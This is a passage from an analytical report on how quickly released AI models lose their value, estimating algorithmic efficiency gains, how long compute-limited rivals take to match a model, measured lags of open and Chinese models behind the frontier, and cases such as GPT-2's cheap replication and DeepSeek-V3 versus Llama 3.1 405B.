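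The same problem affects averages of the estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, combines four annual rates: 3.2× from the prices of open models, 2.7× from Ho and colleagues, 2.5× from image recognition, and 1.1× from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale. The average is about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gave the price-based rate half the total weight because the paper is about the cost of running AI researchers rather than training a model. The other three rates average about 1.9×. The 1.1× covers only one component of training progress, so including it lowers the average for a reason unrelated to replacement cost. Tadepalli used Gundlach and colleagues' older total of 6,930×, but this doesn't affect the average because the scale-independent part is about 2.6× in both versions.

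Ho's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, fits the question of replacement cost better because it covers all training compute, including post-training, and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. At that rate, a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 12 months, with a range of 7 to 40 months. But the estimate is a personal judgment, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next. The rival would also need access to the improvements the estimate includes. It can download public datasets and read published methods, but it may not be able to get a competitor's private data or a strong enough teacher model.

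### A rival confined to small runs

The depreciation formula uses a single g for everyone. If gains depend on scale, each size of run has its own g, and the one that matters for catching up is the rival's. Let g_B be the annual factor for a run of B operations, the largest the rival can carry out. After t years, such a run is as good as one of B × g_B^t operations with the original methods. A rival with a fixed budget has to make that equal to C, the compute of the released model, so:

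T = ln(C/B) / ln(g_B)

As a rough guide to the effect, Gundlach and colleagues' totals imply a factor g of 2.1 for runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations and 1.3 for runs of 10¹⁶. The table below assumes that the leader trained at the larger size and that the logarithm of g rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes.

| Rival's largest run, relative to the leader's | g at that size | T if g were 2.1 at every size | T with the rival's own g |
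| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 1.9 | 3.1 years | 3.5 years |
| One hundredth | 1.8 | 6.2 years | 7.9 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.5 | 12.5 years | 21 years |

Scale dependence therefore adds about five months for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, but almost nine years for a small research group. If the larger rival's budget also grew fourfold a year, scale dependence would add less than a month to its delay. On these figures, scale dependence is a serious obstacle for a university or a small company, but a minor one for a state with a large but limited supply of chips.

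A single innovation whose gain rises steeply with scale would have a larger effect than these averages suggest. For example, a new design might make a run of the leader's size 24 times as compute-efficient, with a gain that grows as quickly with scale as the transformer's did. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then gain about tenfold, just enough to match the leader's old model. A rival with a hundredth would gain only about fourfold, but would need a hundredfold gain to match it. The leader could use its old budget to train a model that would previously have taken 24 times as much compute. Frontier progress would then be much faster than the rivals' catch-up progress.

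Mixture-of-experts designs may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from these designs as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with scale, and both suggest that 2× is too low for large runs.

Other improvements help small runs more than large ones. Forethought also cites research in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but did harm once enough compute was available. The speedrun's gains were also slightly larger for the smaller models. Such improvements can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a modest model while doing little to help anyone replace a frontier model.

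A rival limited to small training runs may also be slower to discover which innovations matter. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described the opposite problem, in which many changes looked good in small runs and failed in large ones. Forethought expects the most important innovations to be hard to miss once runs are big enough, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. But a rival without large runs has to learn about these innovations from someone else. Published weights help because the files show which design the leader chose for a large run, though not what data it used.

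## What an old model is still worth to its users

Estimates of the cost of training an equal model help a developer decide whether to train one. Someone who already has the weights must decide whether to keep running them, and that decision depends on whether another model now does the same work better or more cheaply.

### How fast the price of a given score falls

The prices companies charge for running models show how quickly cheaper alternatives appear. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6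 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 of the price.

That example works out at more than 80× a year, well above the average, because prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Some of the early fall therefore comes from lower profit margins rather than a lower cost of running a model.

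Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the technical part of the fall in prices. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that were the best value when they appeared, the cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 11.7× on a test of competition mathematics. When they included only open-weight models, the cost fell 4.6× on the science test and 4.7× on the mathematics test. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Chips for a given level of performance got about 30% cheaper each year, and after removing that effect, about 3× a year remains for better algorithms. The 90% intervals run from roughly 1.4×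 to 8×.

It is tempting to read this 3× as another estimate of the annual efficiency factor g. But it measures the compute needed to run a model, and developers can reduce that by spending more on training. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) and Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) both score about 67% on MMLU. The Meta model has 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion, so it needs about a ninth as many operations per token. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. DeepMind never published Chinchilla's weights, but anyone who had them would have had little reason to run them by 2024. Going by this pair alone, the use value had mostly gone while the replacement cost had not fallen at all. (Meta wanted a model that was cheap to run. A developer who only wanted to match Chinchilla could probably have used less training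 compute.)

### Why price per token misleads

Many comparisons use the price per token, which is misleading when newer models write longer answers. If each token costs a tenth as much but the model needs 20 times as many, the answer costs twice as much. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes this effect in reasoning models, which use many more tokens per task than ordinary ones. At first they also cost 10 to 80 times as much per token. Then DeepSeek released its R1 model, and within two quarters the ratio of reasoning to ordinary token prices fell from 83 to about a half. Even then, a reasoning model could still cost more per answer because it used more tokens.

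An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices per token fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the tokens each model used, and partly to having more models and a later starting date. Price per token can also understate the saving if a newer model reaches the same score with a shorter answer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year, from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but this is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure because the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs.

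Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and that the whole fall in the price of capability came from new models. Gundlach and colleagues saw the price of some older models rise, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. Better training methods therefore do little to make an old model cheaper to run. Its holder can run it on cheaper chips or with better software, but the model still has the same number of weights.

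### A large old model and a small new one

Suppose a rival has downloaded Llama 3.1 405B, and a newer open model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B does a certain task equally well but reasons at length, so its answers are ten times as long.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Newer small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights used on each token | 405 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations per token | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁹ |
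| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per answer | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Memory for the weights, at two bytes each | 810 GB | 60 GB |

The newer model needs about one-thirteenth as many operations per answer, even though it writes ten times as much. Its answers would have to be 135 times as long as the older model's before it needed as many operations. For this task, the rival gains nothing from the older model's embodied compute, even if it is still far from being able to do an equal training run itself. A rival with few chips has the strongest reason to switch, because the same chips can then produce about 13 times as many answers. It might still keep the older, larger model for tasks that depend on factual knowledge, where small models tend to be weaker.

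A newer model makes an old one less useful to a rival only if the rival can get the newer one, and many of the price records belong to closed models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears because frontier models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This argument is convincing for competition over customers but much weaker for a foreign military, which may not be able to buy GPT-5.6 Luna and would be unwise to send its intelligence reports to an American company. For such a user, an old open model loses its use value only when a better open model appears or the user's own country produces a better one.

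Better open models appear quickly. Epoch AI found that the best ones that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. But if an old release stops mattering because another developer has published something better, a rival can still get the same ability from the newer model. The old release's obsolescence is therefore a poor reason to think that publishing models is harmless.

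### Relative uses and fixed bars

How quickly users abandon an old model depends on what they want it for. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the speed of this decline with weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major company. Developers can switch models there by changing one line of code. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. The old models were still as capable as before, but buyers had better options, and newer models from other companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

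The rate of decline differed greatly between uses. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline at all in translation. A plausible reason is that programmers can always use a model that handles harder problems, so a model's value to them depends mostly on how it compares with the alternatives. Translation is closer to a use with a fixed bar, since a translation that is good enough for its readers stays good enough. The data can't rule out other explanations, such as translation customers making less effort to switch.

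Falling market shares also make old models look less used than they are. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. With a different definition of the frontier, the fall was 39%. The marketplace grew faster than the largest developers, and when Zhang and colleagues used the developers' growth instead, the fall was 67% to 78%. Even on those figures, customers were still paying for models that had lost the lead long before.

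Companies usually stop serving a closed model after about 16 months, and its remaining users then have to switch to another model. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a user whose needs don't change can keep running them as long as suitable hardware exists.

### The Chinese military's Llama

The best-known military use of published weights involved a model that was already well behind the frontier. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT, which they described in a paper that June (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Two of the researchers' three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army.

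Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 13B, as does *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute. In other accounts it is Llama 13B, from the previous generation. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues. Mobile World Live reports that they wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. According to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024), the researchers claimed in their paper that ChatBIT did better than some models that were nearly 90% as capable as OpenAI's.

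Meta replied that the PLA was not authorized to use Llama and that military use broke its terms of service. But as The Decoder points out, the company has limited control over what people do with its open models. Fortune (2024) noted that, within days of the Reuters report, Meta was letting US military contractors use Llama for similar purposes.

These reports show that researchers with ties to the PLA adapted a published American model for military work, but not that any military unit used ChatBIT or that it worked well. Fortune doubted that it would have much impact, since a 13-billion-parameter Llama was far from cutting-edge. That objection is stronger for tasks where ChatBIT would have to outperform a better American model than for sorting and summarizing intelligence reports. For that work, ChatBIT only has to be good enough to be useful, and a more advanced American model would not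 make its summaries any worse.

However, this case is weak evidence of the value of embodied compute. Llama 2 13B took only about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train, and Alibaba had already published models of similar size when the paper appeared. If Meta had kept its weights private, the researchers could probably have built much the same tool on a Chinese model.

### Capabilities with a threshold

Helping with a particular attack also takes a fixed level of skill. Suppose a water utility's control software has a flaw, and a released model is skilled enough to find and exploit it. Later models that can find much subtler flaws may make that model obsolete as a commercial product, but they do nothing to protect the utility, because an attacker can still use the old model.

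For this purpose, the released model becomes harmless only when the utility fixes the flaw. Utilities can use better models to search their own software for flaws, but this protects only those that make the repairs, and some equipment goes for years without updates.

The harm from a release still depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Three periods matter here, all counted from the day of release:

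- T, the time until the attacker could train an equal model;
- R, the time until someone else publishes one;
- D, the time until defenders fix the weakness.

Without the release, the attacker gets the capability after T or R, whichever is shorter, and can use it until D. With the release, the attacker can use it from the first day until D. The release therefore adds a period of exposure equal to the shortest of the three. (This assumes that the attacker can't get the same help from a closed model, whose developer can refuse requests and close accounts.)

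A state with a tenth of the leader's compute and a budget growing fourfold a year could train an equal model after 11 months if g is 3. If defenders need two years to fix the flaw and nobody else publishes an equal model in that time, the release adds 11 months of exposure. For the remaining 13 months, the state could carry out the attack with its own model. At a g of 10, the added exposure falls to 7.5 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore reduces the exposure the release adds, but the utility is no safer because the state has its own model sooner.

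For a small group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget, T is more than eight years at a g of 3. The release adds the full two years of exposure unless another developer publishes an equal model first. If that happens after eight months, the first release adds only eight months of exposure, and the second is responsible for the remaining 16. For attackers this small, the effect of a release depends mostly on how soon other open developers publish equal models, and hardly at all on the group's own ability to train one.

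## Measured lags between leading and following developers

Someone who can't train a model of a given quality has to wait for another developer to publish one. Researchers measure that wait by taking the best open or Chinese model on a given date and counting the months since the leading developers reached the same level. Most of the recent estimates are between four and eight months. They differ partly because some studies define "the same level" more strictly than others.

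### Open, Chinese and small models

Epoch AI measures lags with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many tests on one scale, much as the *Rosetta Stone* paper did. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months.

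This is a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier, but both scores were uncertain enough that the two models might have been equally good.

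The average difference in score also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were 8 points behind, and the leaders gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8 points. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how long it takes for an equal model to become available, because the four-month figure includes some models that are probably a little worse.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in that time was American. Most of the leading open models are now Chinese, so the lags for open models and Chinese models are largely measured on the same models. The difference between the four-month lag for open models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models probably reflects the periods and definitions used more than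 any advantage of open models over Chinese ones.

Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that they match the frontier within a year. This lag applies to what an individual can run at home, not to what an individual could train, since large companies make most of these models, often by distilling bigger ones.

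### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of leading Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI rates models with a simpler version of the *Rosetta Stone* formula, in which every task has the same slope. It weights cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance.

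DeepSeek's own test results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the company acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On public mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, it scored 46% against 79%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look weak. But both models scored about 90% or more on four of the nine tests, so most of the measured gap comes from the other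 five. A different set of hard tests could change the estimated lag by months.

The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at that point. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

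Public scores alone would have made the lag look shorter still. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more generally and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private testers often use outside companies to run open models, though, and a badly configured service can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself, and it still measured a longer lag than the developers' results implied.

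The contrast was sharpest for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the company Arena. A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found it behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for about 20 flaws.

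The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3, but cybersecurity lags for other models are close to the general ones. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on extended attacks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which has little to do with cybersecurity.

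These figures show no clear trend. The open-model lag rose by a month, UK AISI's range fell, and the later cybersecurity estimate is near the top of that lower range. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

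A lag of several months is surprisingly short for developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI examined three ways they might make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Each helps close the gap only if it benefits followers more than leaders.

Following developers seem unlikely to catch up by inventing better methods than the leaders. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and leading companies have more of it and can pay more for researchers. A shortage of chips does push a company to economize, and DeepSeek has produced important innovations, but OpenAI and Google developed many of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

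Followers can copy leaders quickly. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of the debut of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have used half the training compute. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their weights. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the compute needed for research.

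Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps followers. It doesn't take much text, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to smaller models. Based on Anthropic's account of MiniMax's usage, MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 62% on the science test GPQA, where R1 scored 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version still scored 84% on the mathematics test but fell to 34% on GPQA. Based on a wider range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error,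 to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

The newsletter therefore concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier. That is compatible with a short lag, because a follower can stay seven months behind indefinitely.

### Which rates of progress fit the lag

The depreciation formula also gives an estimate of g when the lag and compute gap are known and the growth rate of the rival's budget is assumed.

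The tenfold gap from the earlier examples is a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site, which has 7% of the largest American site's capacity, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, possibly used by ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, or about a ninth of the largest American site's computing power.

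Budget growth is harder to estimate. Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab site will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. Its projection for Horinger implies only about 1.5-fold. At the leading edge, Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The fourfold growth used below is therefore on the high side for China as a whole, and slower growth would make every predicted lag longer.

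Each measured lag is the time between two releases, so the table adds three months for the follower's training run. The last column assumes that distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, which narrows the gap from 10-fold to about 3.3-fold.

| Annual efficiency factor (g) | Predicted lag with a tenfold gap | Predicted lag with distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 18 months | 11 months |
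| 3 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 10.5 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 60 | 8 months | 5.5 months |

The stricter general measurements give lags of six to eight months. Without distillation, only Scher's high figure of 60× fits that range, and it barely does. If distillation narrows the gap threefold, 10× and 16× fit well, and the old estimate of 3× misses by only a month, so the measured lags don't establish that the high figure is right.

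The inference is also very sensitive to small errors. With the full tenfold gap, a lag of eight months implies a g of 63, and a lag of seven months implies 250. With distillation, those values fall to 4.5 and 9. If the follower began its run early enough that the three months made no difference, the tenfold gap would imply a g of 8 for an eight-month lag and 13 for a seven-month lag. The lag is consistent with Ho's best guess of 10×, but it rules out few higher or lower values.

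Comparing individual models is a more direct check because it uses estimates of the follower's actual compute instead of an assumed budget. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150, a difference within the uncertainty. The compute used to reach a similar score therefore fell 11-fold in that time, a rate of about 170× a year. In an earlier pair, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the estimated compute, a rate of about 4,000× a year.

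Training methods do not improve 4,000-fold a year, so some of the saving must have been available when Anthropic released its model, as Shah argued about other inefficient models, or must have come from sources that the compute estimates leave out. In both pairs, the followers also seem to have closed the gap mainly by needing fewer operations, rather than by matching the size of the leaders' training runs. If so, faster growth in their chip supply would have shortened the lag less than the formula implies.

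### What else goes into a lag

A lag reflects everything that helped the follower, including algorithmic progress and chips that the export controls were meant to block. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total compute. If Chinese developers lost a third of the compute available for training, the compute gap would widen by a factor of 1.5. With fourfold budget growth, this would add about two months to the lag at a g of 3 and a little over one month at a g of 10.

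The same estimate implies that all of China had the equivalent of about two million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity alone at about 1.7 million. But a count of chips inside China excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the gap in usable compute may be smaller than the gap in ownership. A lag measured while renting was largely legal is a poor forecast of the later lag if BIS can enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

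Published methods and earlier open models also save followers work, and the measured lag doesn't show how long they would have taken without that help. Even if the lag is seven months, a rival cut off from other developers' chips, papers and models might need much longer. Using the observed lag as T, the time a rival would need to train an equal model by itself, could therefore understate a new release's value.

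The tests are also limited because their tasks are shorter and better defined than most jobs. The longer lag that UK AISI found on extended attacks suggests that open models fall further behind as tasks get longer. A high score doesn't guarantee good work, even for the leading models. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported trying six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee.

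Most of these measurements compare released models. Leading developers keep some of their best models private for safety or commercial reasons, so followers are further behind than the published lags indicate. This matters most for a government worried about its military or intelligence lead, because its agencies may have access to models that never appear in public comparisons.

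## Three released models and what it cost to match them

For a few released models, developers have disclosed enough about training to compare the compute they used with the compute someone else needed to train a similar model. These comparisons can show how much compute a single release gave away, which average lags don't show. The figures below for GPT-2 and both Grok models are rough estimates.

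| Released model | Weights published | Training compute (operations) | Model that matched it with less | Its compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 10²¹ | Karpathy's replication, July 2024 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Qwen-72B, November 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 2 | August 2025 | 3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

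In the last two rows, the cheaper model came out before the developer published the more expensive one.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, private until November because it was worried about misuse. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the cost of training that version at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each. OpenAI never said how many times it ran its 40 gigabytes of text through the model. Gundlach assumes ten passes, which gives about 100 billion tokens and 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/40,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

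In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a model similar to OpenAI's largest GPT-2 for the public to download, three months before OpenAI released its own weights. They put its cost at about $50,000. Training methods had hardly improved in those months, but two people outside a large company could obtain $50,000 of cloud computing.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that matched GPT-2 for $672, the price of renting eight H100s for 24 hours. Starting from $50,000, Gundlach splits the fall into three parts:

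| Source of the fall | Factor over five years | Factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 11× | 1.6× |
| Fewer operations | 3× | 1.25× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.25× | 1.2× |
| Total | 74× | 2.4× |

Only the second row is algorithmic progress in the sense used here, and it gives an annual efficiency factor (g) of 1.25. At that rate, a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute would need more than ten years to catch up. Better chip use also helps the rival by getting more operations out of the same chips, though it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed. With both improvements, the rival would catch up in six years.

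The hardware factor is probably too high. Gundlach uses a speed for the H100 that the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers or in a mode that skips zeros. With the 16-bit numbers Karpathy used, the chip is half as fast, so the hardware factor is about 5.5×, leaving about 4.5× to be explained by better use of the chips. The lower hardware factor also makes it more plausible that OpenAI made 20 passes over its data, as some sources suggest. Gundlach rejects that number because it leaves nothing for better use of the chips, but with the lower factor it leaves about 2×. Twenty passes would double the saving in operations to 6×, for a g of 1.4.

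By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score on 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements originated in the NanoGPT speedrun, and that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

Karpathy's run can have used at most about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations, the most that eight H100s can do in 3.04 hours. That is at least 11 times fewer than GPT-2 took on Gundlach's count. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, which is common in well-run training, the run used 22 times fewer operations than GPT-2, and g is about 1.6.

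In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly splits the 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software that uses the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. The last two multiply to 40-fold, a g of 1.7. A rival limited to 2019 chips would miss the hardware gain but could still get most of the other gains, which together multiply to about 100-fold.

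The data factor is the most disputed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational pages, which probably suits tests of knowledge and reasoning better. In March 2026, switching to another dataset cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Gundlach thinks much of the gain comes from using more text and repeating it less, which OpenAI could have done in 2019 without finding better text. On this view, the quality of the data contributed only 2× to 4×.

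Progress seems to have sped up. Karpathy's runs in 2024 and 2026 both used eight H100s, but the training time fell from 24 hours to three in about a year and a half, a factor of 3.8 per year without newer chips. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 run had to match GPT-2 on only one test, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The models are also tiny, and even within this project, Karpathy found that settings tuned on smaller models didn't carry over to larger ones. The case is therefore weak evidence about the cost of matching a model forty thousand times as expensive.

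### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 on December 26. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 11.5 times fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

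The companies' own records of chip time support this ratio. Meta reported 31 million hours on H100s, about 11 times the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same speed at this kind of arithmetic.

DeepSeek tested both models and published these scores:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
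| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.1% | 24.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's model on the first test and beat it on the others, so a model exactly as good as Meta's would probably have needed even less compute. Its large lead in mathematics deserves some caution, because Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. They found that models from the same developer varied by 186× in how efficiently they turned compute into mathematics scores, compared with 41× for general scores. But DeepSeek-V3 also did better on factual questions, where small models tend to fall behind. It uses few weights on any one token, but it has more weights in total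 than Llama in which to store facts.

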